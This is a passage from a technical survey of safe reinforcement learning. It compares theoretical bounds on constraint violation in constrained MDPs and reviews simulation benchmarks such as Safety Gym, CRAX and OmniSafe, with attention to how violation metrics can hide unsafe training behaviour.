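The most common solution is to assume that a strictly feasible policy is known in advance. Stradi and colleagues point out that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. This assumption suits a robot arm better than a drone in flight, which would fall if it did nothing.

A model of the surroundings also helps, because Car can then rule out some worlds without trying them. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as safe only if its own cost is within the threshold and every state it can lead to offers another safe action. Driving into a dead end lined with hazards incurs no cost on the way in, but leaves Car without a safe next move. Some earlier methods the paper describes start from a known safe region and expand it, checking that the agent can reach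 each new state and return from it.

The third possibility is smoothness, which means that cost changes only gradually as behaviour changes. The short cut was a problem because Car had tried nothing like it. If the designer knows how fast cost can change, Car can instead explore through small changes that stay within the limit. Suppose that shifting Car's route by a centimetre adds at most 2 unsafe steps per episode. If the current route costs 15, every route within 5 centimetres of it is within the limit of 25. Car can drive one of them, measure its cost and extend the safe range from there. But if the true rate is 4 per centimetre, the guarantee no longer holds.

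### Regret, violation and cancellation

Theorists measure learning with two running totals. They usually let the learner choose a new policy for every episode, so $k$ counts both. Regret is the reward lost by not having used the best feasible policy $\pi^*$ from the start:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k)\bigr).$$

In the example, always taking the detour in the good world gives a regret of $10K$, which grows in proportion to the number of episodes. If a learner improves, its regret grows more slowly. The standard target is growth proportional to $\sqrt K$, which means that with four times as many episodes, the total regret doubles and the average regret per episode halves.

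Cumulative violation is the same kind of sum for cost, but there are two versions of it:

$$\text{net} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_C(\pi_k)-d\bigr), \qquad \text{actual} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\;J_C(\pi_k)-d\bigr).$$

Suppose four policies in a row have expected costs of 35, 15, 35 and 15 against a limit of 25. The differences of +10, −10, +10 and −10 sum to a net violation of 0, but the actual violation, which counts only the positive differences, is 20. Over 10,000 episodes of this pattern, the net violation is still 0, while the actual violation is 50,000 unsafe steps and half the policies exceed the limit. Stradi and colleagues note that avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash.

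Many early bounds for multiplier methods apply only to the net sum of violations. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) attributes this limitation to the methods themselves, following a 2020 analysis by Efroni and others. The oscillation described earlier can produce costs much like 35, 15, 35, 15, and a sharper proof would not remove those violations.

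### Bounds that count every violation

The algorithm of Müller and colleagues first runs a known, strictly feasible policy until it has a reasonable model of the task. It then switches to an augmented Lagrangian, whose extra penalty grows steeply from one episode to the next. In each episode, the algorithm nearly solves the penalized problem on its estimated model, instead of taking one small step towards a solution. This suppresses the oscillation, and both regret and actual violation grow only as $\sqrt K$.

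Violations still occur in the second phase because the algorithm deliberately underestimates the cost of actions it has rarely tried, so that it explores them. The bound makes large violations increasingly rare. If the total violation over $K$ episodes were $10\sqrt K$, it would be 1,000 after 10,000 episodes, and at most 100 policies could be over the limit by 10 or more. After a million episodes, the total would be 10,000, and at most 1,000 policies could be that far over. The maximum share falls from 1% to 0.1%, although the number rises. Müller and colleagues call their algorithm provably safe while exploring, but this overstates the guarantee because the bound allows the total violation to keep growing.

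Efroni and others had already achieved a $\sqrt K$ bound without cancellation, but their method solves a large linear program in every episode. Later researchers sought the same result with policy optimization, which requires much less computation. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses a method whose latest policy converges, not just the average over all policies, and its bound grows as $K^{0.93}$. This guarantee is weak because halving the average violation per episode would take about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a $\sqrt K$ bound.

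Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, closed the gap with a multiplier that switches between zero and a fixed large value instead of building up. It takes the large value in episodes where a deliberately low estimate of the policy's cost exceeds the limit. For an episode of 1,000 steps in which some policy has zero cost, the large value would be $1{,}001/25$, or about 40, which is high enough that no policy can gain from a violation. The designer has to supply the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraints, which is hard to know before learning.

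### Zero violation from a known safe policy

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that achieves zero violation with high probability, provided it starts with a strictly feasible policy and knows that policy's cost. The algorithm adds an allowance to each estimate to make it optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. The allowance for a state and action shrinks as the agent gathers data on them. The agent runs only the known policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. For the detour, that midpoint is 20. The algorithm then picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. Regret still grows as $\sqrt K$.

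A method by Stradi and colleagues, S-OPS, uses the lottery from the two-world example directly. Before each episode, it runs a promising new policy with probability

$$p = \frac{d - c}{w - c},$$

and the known policy otherwise, where $c$ is the known policy's cost and $w$ a pessimistic estimate of the new one's. With $c = 15$ and $w = 1{,}000$, $p$ is about 1%. Once the data bring $w$ down to 100, it is 12%, and when $w$ reaches 25 the agent no longer needs the known policy.

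The guarantee covers the average over the lottery. If the draw selects the new policy, Car follows it for the whole episode and may be unsafe at every step. An algorithm with zero violation can still produce a rare, terrible episode like policy B's in the previous section.

The size of the known policy's margin determines how quickly the agent can learn. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove this with a refined two-world argument. In their construction, two rewarding actions swap costs between the worlds, so an agent that has to be safe in both can try them only rarely, and each trial gives only a little information. The agent has to rely on its known policy for a number of episodes of the order of

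$$\frac{1}{\text{known margin} \times \text{largest possible margin}},$$

with both margins measured as shares of the largest possible cost. If Car's known policy costs 20, its margin is 5 steps in 1,000, or 0.005. If a perfectly safe policy exists, the largest margin is 0.025. The formula gives 8,000 episodes, out of the 10,000 in Car's whole training run, and halving the known margin doubles the figure. These numbers leave out a constant factor and describe a worst case. But no algorithm with zero violation can escape the dependence on the two margins. Zuo and Stradi's own algorithm matches it, apart from logarithmic factors, by first searching safely for a policy with a larger margin and then using that as the fallback.

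A designer may have a safe policy without knowing its cost. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent run such a policy until its measured safety margin is three times the statistical uncertainty. The rule allows for any cost between zero and the maximum, since the average could conceal rare disasters. For a Car policy that costs 15, in a run of a million episodes with 95% confidence, the rule would stop after about 820,000 episodes. None of them would violate the constraint, but Car would learn only that the policy is safe. If the designer knew that no episode could cost more than 100, about 8,200 episodes would be enough.

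### When nobody knows a safe policy

If a strictly feasible policy exists but the learner does not have it, some violation is unavoidable, so the aim is to bound the total. Liu and colleagues reported such a bound in 2021, assuming that the learner knows how far below the limit a strictly feasible policy stays. Their algorithm aims below the real limit by an amount that shrinks over time. However, they measure the net sum, so later episodes below the limit can cancel earlier violations. With a limit of 25, episodes scoring 35, 15, 35 and 15 would count as zero total violation.

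Stradi and colleagues bounded the actual sum, and in October 2026 Li and colleagues extended this approach to tasks with several competing objectives. Training begins with an estimation phase that ignores reward and tries only to reduce cost, focusing on whichever constraint the agent violates most. The policies used in this phase may be unsafe, and the phase ends when their average cost is clearly below the limit. If it lasts $t_s$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the total violation is at most $H t_s$, however long training continues, and with high probability every later policy is feasible.

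The fallback this phase produces picks one of the phase's policies at random. If there were four equally likely policies with costs of 35, 15, 5 and 5, the expected cost would be 15, well within a limit of 25, even though the fallback would run the unsafe policy a quarter of the time.

A total that does not grow with training can also be very large. According to Li and colleagues' formula, the estimation phase takes at most on the order of $H^4S^2A$ episodes divided by the square of the largest margin, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. For a grid of 25 squares with four actions, 20 steps per episode and a margin of 5, that is 16 million episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The phase may end much sooner in practice, but the proof does not guarantee it.

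Zuo and colleagues bound violations of a limit that applies at every step, again without a known safe policy. They add up the excess at each step, with no cancellation between steps or episodes, and the total grows as $\sqrt K$. If every unsafe action is over the threshold by at least some fixed amount, the total grows far more slowly, as a power of $\log K$. Borderline actions lead to more violations because it takes many trials to tell a cost just above the threshold from one just below it.

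### Smoothness and the log barrier

LB-SGD, the algorithm that Ni and Kamgarpour analyse, comes from *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It starts from a known, strictly feasible policy and uses a logarithmic penalty like the one described earlier. It differs from other barrier methods in how it chooses the step size, using smoothness to obtain a safety guarantee.

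Let $s$ be a cautious estimate of the room left under the limit, $g$ a cautious estimate of how steeply cost changes in the direction of the step, and $M$ an upper bound on the curvature of the cost function. The algorithm keeps the length of each step to at most

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{Ms} + 2g}.$$

Over such a step, cost can rise by at most $gr + Mr^2/2$, which is never more than half of $s$. If the estimates are right, the agent can therefore approach the limit but not cross it. In the earlier example with a cost of $x^2$ and a limit of 1, a linear prediction from $x = 0.5$ allowed a step of 0.75 and led to a cost of 1.56. From the same point, $s = 0.75$, $g = 1$ and $M = 2$, so the longest step now allowed is 0.23, which leads to a cost of 0.54.

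This caution takes a lot of data. Ni and Kamgarpour show that the number of episodes needed for an accurate update grows as $1/s^4$, where $s$ is the room left under the limit, so halving that room requires 16 times as many episodes. The total data requirement grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward, so halving $\varepsilon$ requires 64 times as much data. The proof also assumes that whenever the policy is near the limit, some change to it would move it away at no less than a minimum rate. Without this assumption, the policy can drift so close to the limit that accurate estimates would need an enormous number of episodes.

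In a small gridworld, LB-SGD kept every policy feasible and computed its step sizes automatically. Interior-point policy optimization and a multiplier method also stayed feasible, but only after Ni and Kamgarpour tuned both methods' step sizes by hand. Interior-point policy optimization uses the same barrier as LB-SGD, but with a fixed step size.

### Zero violation on average

Some "zero violation" guarantees apply only to an average. Bai and colleagues, in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021), bound the violation of the average over all the policies in a run. Müller and colleagues class this among the guarantees that allow cancellation. Ni and Kamgarpour's comparison lists a later method from Bai's group as "averaged zero", separately from safe exploration.

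A learner can bring its average violation to zero by aiming slightly below the real limit. Suppose the limit is 25, the learner aims for 24, and its policies alternate between costs of 34 and 14. The average cost is 24, so a returned policy that picks one of them at random is feasible, but half the policies the robot ran exceeded the limit by 9. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) also analyses a tightened limit and counts the reward lost through tightening as part of the regret.

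The weaker guarantee requires less data. The later method from Bai's group needs data in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^4$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^6$ for LB-SGD. At ε = 0.1, if the constants were equal, keeping every policy feasible with LB-SGD would take 100 times as much data.

### Small tables and neural networks

All the methods in the table below except LB-SGD are tabular, meaning the learner keeps separate counts for every state and action.

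| What the learner knows in advance | Guarantee during learning, with high probability | Proved by | Kind of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe policy | Actual violation on single steps grows as $\sqrt K$ | Zuo and colleagues | Tabular |
| A strictly feasible policy | Actual violation grows as $\sqrt K$ | Müller and colleagues | Tabular |
| The cost of a safe policy, but not the policy | Net violation stays bounded | Liu and colleagues | Tabular |
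| Only that a strictly feasible policy exists | Actual violation stays bounded, with none after the estimation phase | Li and colleagues | Tabular |
| A strictly feasible policy and its cost | No violation | Liu and colleagues, Zuo and Stradi | Tabular |
| A strictly feasible policy and the smoothness of the cost | No violation | Ni and Kamgarpour | Includes some neural networks |

The car's sensor readings are continuous, so it rarely sees exactly the same state twice. A tabular method would have almost no data on any one state, so its allowances for uncertainty would never shrink and it would stay with the known policy indefinitely. Dividing the readings into coarse cells gives the method repeated visits to count, but the guarantee then depends on every state within a cell being equally safe. Liu and colleagues mention an analysis by Ding and others that handles large state spaces with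 linear approximations, but its bound on violation still grows as $\sqrt K$.

LB-SGD adjusts a policy's weights and does not count states, so its theory can cover neural networks. For a network that chooses between a few discrete actions, the designer has to restrict the weights so that the policy never becomes fully deterministic. Policies that draw continuous actions from a bell curve meet this condition without restricted weights. The condition matters for reaching a good policy. The safety proof relies instead on the known starting policy, the available direction away from the constraint limit, and the smoothness bound.

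The smoothness bound $M$, which the algorithm takes as an input, is the hardest to supply. In the proof, $M$ grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, a factor of 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99. It also depends on how sharply the network's action probabilities can change with its weights. For a deep network, a value that is certainly large enough may make the steps too small to be useful, and a smaller guess removes the guarantee. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether safe exploration itself requires so much data or whether the requirement comes only from their algorithm and its analysis.

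## Simulation experiments: how often agents break the limit while learning

Guarantees that hold throughout learning mostly apply to tasks with few enough states to list in a table. For neural networks, the evidence about violations during training comes mainly from simulators, where researchers can let agents break the limit and count how often they do. Agents that finish training close to the limit have often been far above it earlier. A method's measured violations also depend on what the researchers count and how they set the method up. For example, a penalty method called P3O had the smallest total excess over the limit in one comparison and the largest on nearly every task in another.

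### What each measure leaves out

Suppose two simulated Cars train for 300 rounds each, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The first Car's policies average 225 unsafe steps per episode for the first 30 rounds and 20 after that. The second Car's policies alternate between averages of 28 and 22 throughout training.

| Measure | Early burst | Hovering |
|---|---|---|
| Final cost | 20 | 25 |
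| Cost rate (limit 0.025) | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| Summed excess over the limit | 6,000 | 450 |
| Violation frequency, all rounds | 10% | 50% |
| Violation frequency, skipping the first 30% of rounds | 0% | 50% |
| Average time to return to safety | 30 rounds | 1 round |

Final cost is the average cost at the end of training, so it doesn't measure the burst. Papers also define the end differently: *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 episodes of the final policy, while *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses the last 5% of training.

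The cost rate averages the burst over all of training, so a longer run makes it look smaller. If the Car with the burst trained for ten times as long, with 20 unsafe steps in each additional episode, its cost rate would fall to 0.022, which is within the limit, although the burst did just as much harm. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this problem for runs of very different lengths.

Summed excess separates the two Cars most clearly. Tomilin and colleagues average the excess over training and divide it by the limit, which gives 0.8 for the Car with the burst and 0.06 for the Car that hovered. However, a Car that stayed 20 over the limit for all 300 rounds would have the same summed excess as the Car with the burst, 6,000.

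Violation frequency is the share of rounds over the limit, regardless of how far over they are, so the hovering Car looks five times worse than the Car with the burst. Belouadah and colleagues start counting only after 30% of training, which would give the Car with the burst a frequency of zero. They also measure time to safety, the number of rounds from the start of a breach until cost is back within the limit. This identifies long breaches, but it is undefined for a breach that is still going on when training ends.

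Some researchers measure violations in separate test episodes. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), for example, reports the share of held-out episodes that contain any violation. This is a fair way to judge a finished policy, but it leaves out what the agent did while learning. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended in 2019 that any measure of safe exploration include all of the agent's actual experience.

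### Long runs of unsafe steps

These measures also ignore whether unsafe steps are consecutive. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that a long stay in a forbidden area is more harmful than a few brief contacts with its edge and teaches the agent less about where that edge is.

Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) is based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, divided by the episode's length. The highest value in each batch of episodes is recorded, and these values are averaged separately for each third of training. The average can also be restricted to the worst batches, as with CVaR. In 50-step episodes, an EMCC of 0.5 corresponds to 25 unsafe steps in a row.

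Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms on Circle2D, a small task in which the agent moves towards a target inside a forbidden circle. Each episode lasts 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC (which limits CVaR) both had a cost rate of 0.11. But CPO's EMCC fell from 0.47 in the first third of training to 0.20 in the last, while WCSAC's fell only from 0.56 to 0.50.

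A method can also finish with a low cost after a bad training run. On an easier level, a multiplier method called SAC-Lagrangian finished with a cost of 3.3, which was within the limit, while CPO finished with 7.0, which was over it. Yet SAC-Lagrangian had the higher EMCC in every third of training.

A policy can also have a low EMCC and still be infeasible. TRPO with a multiplier had the lowest EMCC late in training on three of the four levels because it had learned to go straight through the forbidden circle. The crossing took about nine steps, which gives an EMCC of roughly 0.18 but a cost of 9, nearly twice the limit.

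EMCC is useful when episodes can end early. Suppose one robot falls after 40 steps, 30 of them unsafe, and another runs for 1,000 steps, 60 of them unsafe. The first has half the cost per episode, although it was unsafe for three quarters of its steps. Eckel and colleagues found this effect with Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit. Early in training, TRPO with a multiplier had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, a log-barrier method. But its episodes were much shorter, and its EMCC was higher (0.85 versus 0.76).

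EMCC uses the worst episode in each batch, so it also depends on how many episodes a batch contains. In these experiments, CPO and TRPO had batches of 10 or 20 episodes, while the SAC methods had one episode per batch. If 5% of an agent's episodes were unsafe from start to finish and the rest had no violations, the worst tenth of one-episode batches would average 0.5. With ten episodes per batch, about 40% of batches would contain an unsafe episode, so the worst tenth would average 1, twice as high for the same behaviour.

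This weakens one of the paper's comparisons. In a task where a robot circles near a boundary, SAC-Lagrangian had about twice the cost rate of TRPO with a multiplier, but a far lower EMCC. Eckel and colleagues treat the lower EMCC as a sign of safer exploration, but the smaller batches may explain part of it. In the comparison of CPO with WCSAC, the bias has the opposite effect, so the real difference may be larger than reported.

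For CPO and TRPO, EMCC mostly fell as training went on, and Eckel and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous exploration usually happens early. A violation frequency calculated without the first 30% of training therefore leaves out the period when these methods are likely to do the most harm.

### Safety Gym in 2019

Ray and colleagues compared three constrained algorithms with two unconstrained ones on 18 Safety Gym tasks, one for each combination of three robots, three goals and two hazard densities. Every task had a cost limit of 25, and they trained each algorithm three times per task with different random seeds. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1. Violation is the excess over the limit at the end of training, while the cost rate covers the whole run.

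| Algorithm | Return | Final violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO, whose theory had suggested that every policy would nearly satisfy the constraint, finished with 59% of the violation of an agent that ignored cost. On the four-legged Doggo, its violation was slightly worse than PPO's, at 1.065 times as much. The multiplier methods, which have no such theory, almost eliminated the final violation. Ray and colleagues say these results contradict those from 2017. They attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the learned failure predictor, which had given CPO a safety margin in most of the 2017 tasks.

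Later results for CPO are less extreme. Belouadah and colleagues ran it with five seeds on updated versions of these tasks, with a cost limit of 25. It finished slightly over the limit on two goal tasks, with costs of 26.9 and 27.4, and further over on a button task, with a cost of 33.3.

The multiplier methods had low violation partly because they achieved little. PPO-Lagrangian earned 24% of PPO's return on average and none with Doggo. Ray and colleagues concluded that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn to walk safely, even though unconstrained ones could learn to walk.

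The cost rates in the table are relative to PPO's, so they cannot show whether the average episode during training met the limit. If PPO had a cost rate of 0.1 on a task, a score of 0.245 would mean a cost rate of 0.0245, just within the limit of 0.025. If PPO's cost rate were 0.2, the same score would mean 0.049, almost twice the limit.

With only three seeds, small differences in the table mean little. When Tomilin and colleagues later ran 20 seeds on their own tasks, they found that a 95% confidence interval based on three seeds extended about 40% above and below the average. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. The gap between 0.593 and 0.026 is unlikely to be due to chance, because each figure is an average of 54 runs.

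### Learning from stored experience

Ray and colleagues also point to a limitation that better tuning can't remove. PPO, TRPO and CPO are on-policy methods, which learn from the latest batch of experience and then discard it. An agent that keeps no record of past accidents has to keep having them to keep learning from them. Ray and colleagues therefore thought that methods that store past experience or learn a model of the environment were especially promising.

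Off-policy methods such as soft actor-critic (SAC) have such a memory, called a replay buffer, and learn from each stored step many times. In the experiments of Eckel and colleagues, this did not by itself make training safer. On three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all three off-policy methods had higher cost rates than both on-policy ones. In the goal task, two of the SAC methods had a cost rate of 0.06, compared with 0.01 for CPO and 0.05 for TRPO with a multiplier. Part of the difference is that the two SAC methods learned to reach many goals, while CPO and TRPO earned no reward. On Circle2D the results were mixed.

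Tomilin and colleagues found that SAC with a multiplier finished within the limit on all four tasks they tested. On two of them, its costs were 5.4 and 0.4, far below the limit. They do not report its violations during training.

### CRAX: 500 million steps per run

The CRAX benchmark runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor, and simulates up to about 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their whole evaluation took two weeks on one processor and would have taken nearly a year with the older software. The faster simulation let them use ten seeds and train every agent for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as Car agents were trained for in 2019.

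The eight tasks include driving to goals, pushing a block, circling inside a boundary, walking under a low ceiling and walking with some feet off the ground. Each task has three difficulty levels. All the results below use the default cost limit of 25 per episode. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven ways of handling cost, with plain PPO as a reference.

PPO with a multiplier finished within the limit in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, the highest share, but often earned little reward. FOCOPS, which limits how far each update moves the policy, finished within the limit in 83%, PID in 79%, P3O in 71% and a fixed penalty in 50%. These percentages can exaggerate small differences, because a cost of 25.1 counts as unsafe. On the middle level, PID exceeded the limit in half of the tasks, but never by more than 1.5.

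Tomilin and colleagues also measured summed excess during training for four of the methods on the easiest level. The table gives final costs for five of the eight tasks and shows whether the methods went over the limit at any recorded point.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | P3O | FOCOPS | Over the limit during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Velocity | 1,153 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 19.3 | 3.1 | All four except FOCOPS |
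| Point Push | 228 | 17.6 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 24.4 | All four |
| Point Circle | 45 | 25.3 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 32.5 | All four |
| Humanoid Height | 20 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.4 | None |
| Walker Pathway | 15 | 16.6 | 12.6 | 16.2 | 6.2 | None |

Humanoid Velocity, in which a two-legged robot has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit, is the clearest example of violations that don't show up in the final cost. All four methods finished well within the cost limit, but three exceeded it during training. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself. With episodes of 2,000 steps, that adds up to roughly 6 million units of cost beyond what the limit allowed. FOCOPS stayed within the limit but barely learned the task, earning less than a tenth of the reward of PPO with a multiplier.

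On Point Push and Point Circle, every method violated the limit noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent first has to discover which behaviour is unsafe. That fits the two-world argument in the previous section, but it can't be the whole explanation for Point Circle, where three of the four methods were still over the limit after 500 million steps, which was plenty of time to discover the boundary. Methods that aim for the limit and keep missing it slightly would also produce this result.

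The lack of violations on Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway is weak evidence that the methods prevent them. Even PPO, which ignores the constraint, finished within the limit on both tasks, so the limit hardly restricted the agents.

P3O learned fastest on average but had the largest total excess over the limit on every task with violations except Point Circle. PID had less excess than the plain multiplier on every task where either exceeded the limit. Their final costs were similar, and Tomilin and colleagues note that final results alone would not have shown this difference.

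Even these figures may omit short breaches, because Tomilin and colleagues recorded cost only once every million steps, a tenth of Car's entire training run in 2019.

### Starting with easier tasks or an unsafe policy

Tomilin and colleagues tried two ways of preparing agents for the hardest level. In the curriculum trials, an agent trained on the three levels in turn, with a third of the steps on each. In the transfer trials, plain PPO trained a policy on the hardest level for half of the steps, and a constrained method then continued training that policy.

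The curriculum improved results on Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height. On Reacher Reach, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target without crossing hazards, it raised the reward of every method except PID. It did not help on Point Goal. Transfer helped only on Walker Pathway, where normally trained agents had been too cautious to use their cost allowance. On Reacher Reach, every method except FOCOPS was over the limit after transfer, which suggests that an unsafe policy can be hard to correct.

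Transfer would be a poor choice for a robot that learns on real hardware, regardless of its effect on the final policy, because half of the training has no constraint. On the hardest level of Point Goal, a full run of plain PPO ended with a cost of 193 per episode. A curriculum might reduce violations by letting the agent make its early mistakes among fewer hazards, but these trials don't test that. Tomilin and colleagues report summed excess only for agents that trained directly on the easiest level.

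### Why PID looks better in some experiments than in others

Spoor and colleagues trained agents in 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Most runs used a fixed penalty weight, with 25 different weights per task, to map how much reward an agent can earn at each level of cost. The others compared the best fixed weight from that map, the plain multiplier and PID as ways of meeting a given limit. Each method was tested at two cost limits per task, or 16 settings in all, with ten seeds per setting.

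Over the last 5% of training, the plain multiplier's average exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 settings, never by more than 3. PID's average exceeded it in 7. PID did worst relative to the limit on the Point robot's goal task, where it averaged 27.5 against a limit of 10, while the plain multiplier averaged 9.1. The fixed weight also exceeded the limit in 7 settings, even though Spoor and colleagues had chosen it from a full map of the task.

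Costs also exceeded the limit in some cases where the average was within it. On the HalfCheetah robot, PID's average cost was 16.8, below the limit of 25, but the standard deviation was 28.3. Costs can't be negative, so a spread that wide means some were above 25. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

These results seem to contradict CRAX, where PID always had less excess than the plain multiplier. One reason is that the two measures cover different periods. CRAX sums excess over all of training, so large early breaches, which PID is designed to reduce, dominate the total. An average over the last 5% of training leaves those breaches out and depends on where cost finally settles, so a method could do well on the CRAX measure and badly on this one.

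The settings probably matter more. Spoor and colleagues' formulas and settings imply that the plain multiplier rose by 0.035 for each unit of excess in a round, while the integral term in their PID rule rose by 0.0001. By the argument in the section on multipliers, raising λ by 1 takes a summed excess of about 29 with the plain update and 10,000 with PID's integral term. Training lasted 1,750 rounds, so an agent trained with PID would have to average almost 6 over the limit throughout to reach that total.

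The proportional term, which should respond at once, was just as weak. An excess of 20 added only 0.002 to λ. In CRAX, the same excess in a 1,000-step episode added 0.2, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the two programs scale rewards differently. Spoor and colleagues set the derivative term to zero. They describe this as the most common setting in practice and acknowledge that they tried only one. Their results are good evidence that a poorly tuned PID rule can fail, but weak evidence against PID control in general.

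Belouadah and colleagues report a third comparison of PID and the plain multiplier, on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds and 500 rounds of training. PID was over the limit in more rounds than the plain multiplier on seven of the nine tasks, but it got back under the limit faster on seven of the nine. On Hopper, for example, PID was over the limit in about 114 rounds and the plain multiplier in 83, but the average breach lasted 9 rounds with PID and 21 with the plain multiplier.

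A controller that keeps cost close to the limit, like the Car in the earlier example, is likely to breach it often but briefly. That would reconcile these results with the lower summed excess in CRAX if the breaches were also small, but frequency and duration don't measure how far cost exceeded the limit.

Belouadah and colleagues' method, CSPO, had the shortest average breaches on six of the nine tasks, and APPO, which has a similar extra penalty, had the shortest on the other three. CSPO did not always have the fewest rounds over the limit. On the Point robot's button task, it had 104, compared with 83 for the plain multiplier. An immediate penalty therefore speeds up the agent's recovery more consistently than it reduces how often the agent goes over the limit.

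Hazra and colleagues report a similar difficulty on another set of simulated tasks, with a limit of 25. Most of the algorithms they compared failed to settle on a consistently safe policy because training oscillated near the limit. Their own method violated the limit least overall but still exceeded it noticeably on one task in which a car has to reach a target.

### Episode costs in the OmniSafe case study

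Spoor's and Belouadah's groups both used OmniSafe, a software library of constrained algorithms. OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the costs of individual episodes from all 10 million steps of training, on four tasks with five seeds. These plots are closer to what a robot experiences than a curve of averages. PPO with a multiplier had wide swings in cost and the most extreme values, which PID reduced markedly. CPO earned high rewards, but its costs also fluctuated widely. PCPO, a related method that uses projection, was more conservative.

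However, OmniSafe removed all data points more than three standard deviations from the average before plotting. This common way of tidying a graph can remove the most dangerous episodes. For policy B, from the section on types of constraint, the cut-off would be about 493, so the filter would delete every episode with a cost of 1,000 and make the policy look perfectly safe.

The case study's results for P3O also differ from those in CRAX. In OmniSafe, P3O went over the limit in a smaller share of episodes than a plain multiplier did. P3O also had the lowest summed excess of ten algorithms in the comparison by Milosevic and colleagues, described earlier, but usually had the highest of four in CRAX.

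A likely reason is the small initial penalty. The CRAX version starts the penalty weight at 0.01 and raises it by 10% at a time while the agent is over the limit, so the weight takes 49 increases to reach 1. Belouadah and colleagues, who ran P3O in the OmniSafe library, set the weight at 20. Starting the weight near zero has the same weakness as starting a multiplier at zero.

Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget to the state, is similarly sensitive to its settings. OmniSafe lists it among the methods with smaller extremes, but in CRAX it met the limit in only 25% of cases. Tomilin and colleagues found that the rate at which the method discounts the budget accounted for most of the difference. On Point Goal, changing this rate from 0.99 to 0.999 cut the final cost from 94 to 0.2, but the reward fell from 35 to slightly below zero. Rankings of methods by training-time violation therefore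 partly reflect the settings used. Researchers can search for good settings in a simulator, but on a physical robot every trial run would add violations.

### Damage and hazards that the cost leaves out

Simulated robots do not wear out or break. When the humanoid in CRAX falls, the episode ends and the next one begins with an undamaged robot. At CRAX's control rate of one action every 0.015 seconds, 500 million steps would take a real robot 87 days of continuous movement, plus the time lost to falls, repairs and overheated motors.

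Cost is also a crude measure of damage. Safety Gym's hazards have no physical effect on the robot, and by default an unsafe step incurs the same cost whether the robot brushes against an object or hits it at full speed. A robot that crashes once and stops could have a much lower total cost than one that scrapes gently along a wall, even though the crash might be the only one of the two that requires repairs.

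The simulators also make hazards easier to detect. Safety Gym's standard sensors calculate readings from the positions of objects, with a separate set for each kind of object, so the robot never has to work out whether something ahead is a hazard or a goal. When Tomilin and colleagues gave agents camera images instead, the agents earned less reward and did not reliably stay within the limit, even on the three tasks that were easiest to learn from images. On the other five tasks, even plain PPO failed to learn anything useful.

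Two simulations of the same task can give different amounts of violation. To check their software, Tomilin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot under a speed limit in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, using PPO with a multiplier. The final rewards were similar and cost oscillated around the limit in both, but the overshoot was smaller in CRAX. The two programs differ in how they handle contact with the ground and how they restrict the robot's actions. The amount of violation on a physical robot could differ from both.

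Every measure in this section counts only what the cost function includes. The easier version of Safety Gym's goal task has a fragile vase in the room, but its cost function excludes collisions with the vase, so an agent could hit it in every episode and still finish training with a cost rate of zero. The easier pushing task also excludes collisions with its pillar. In the CRAX pushing task, only the robot's own contact with hazards counts, so the block can pass through them without adding to the cost.

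## Simulation experiments that give the learner prior knowledge or an action filter

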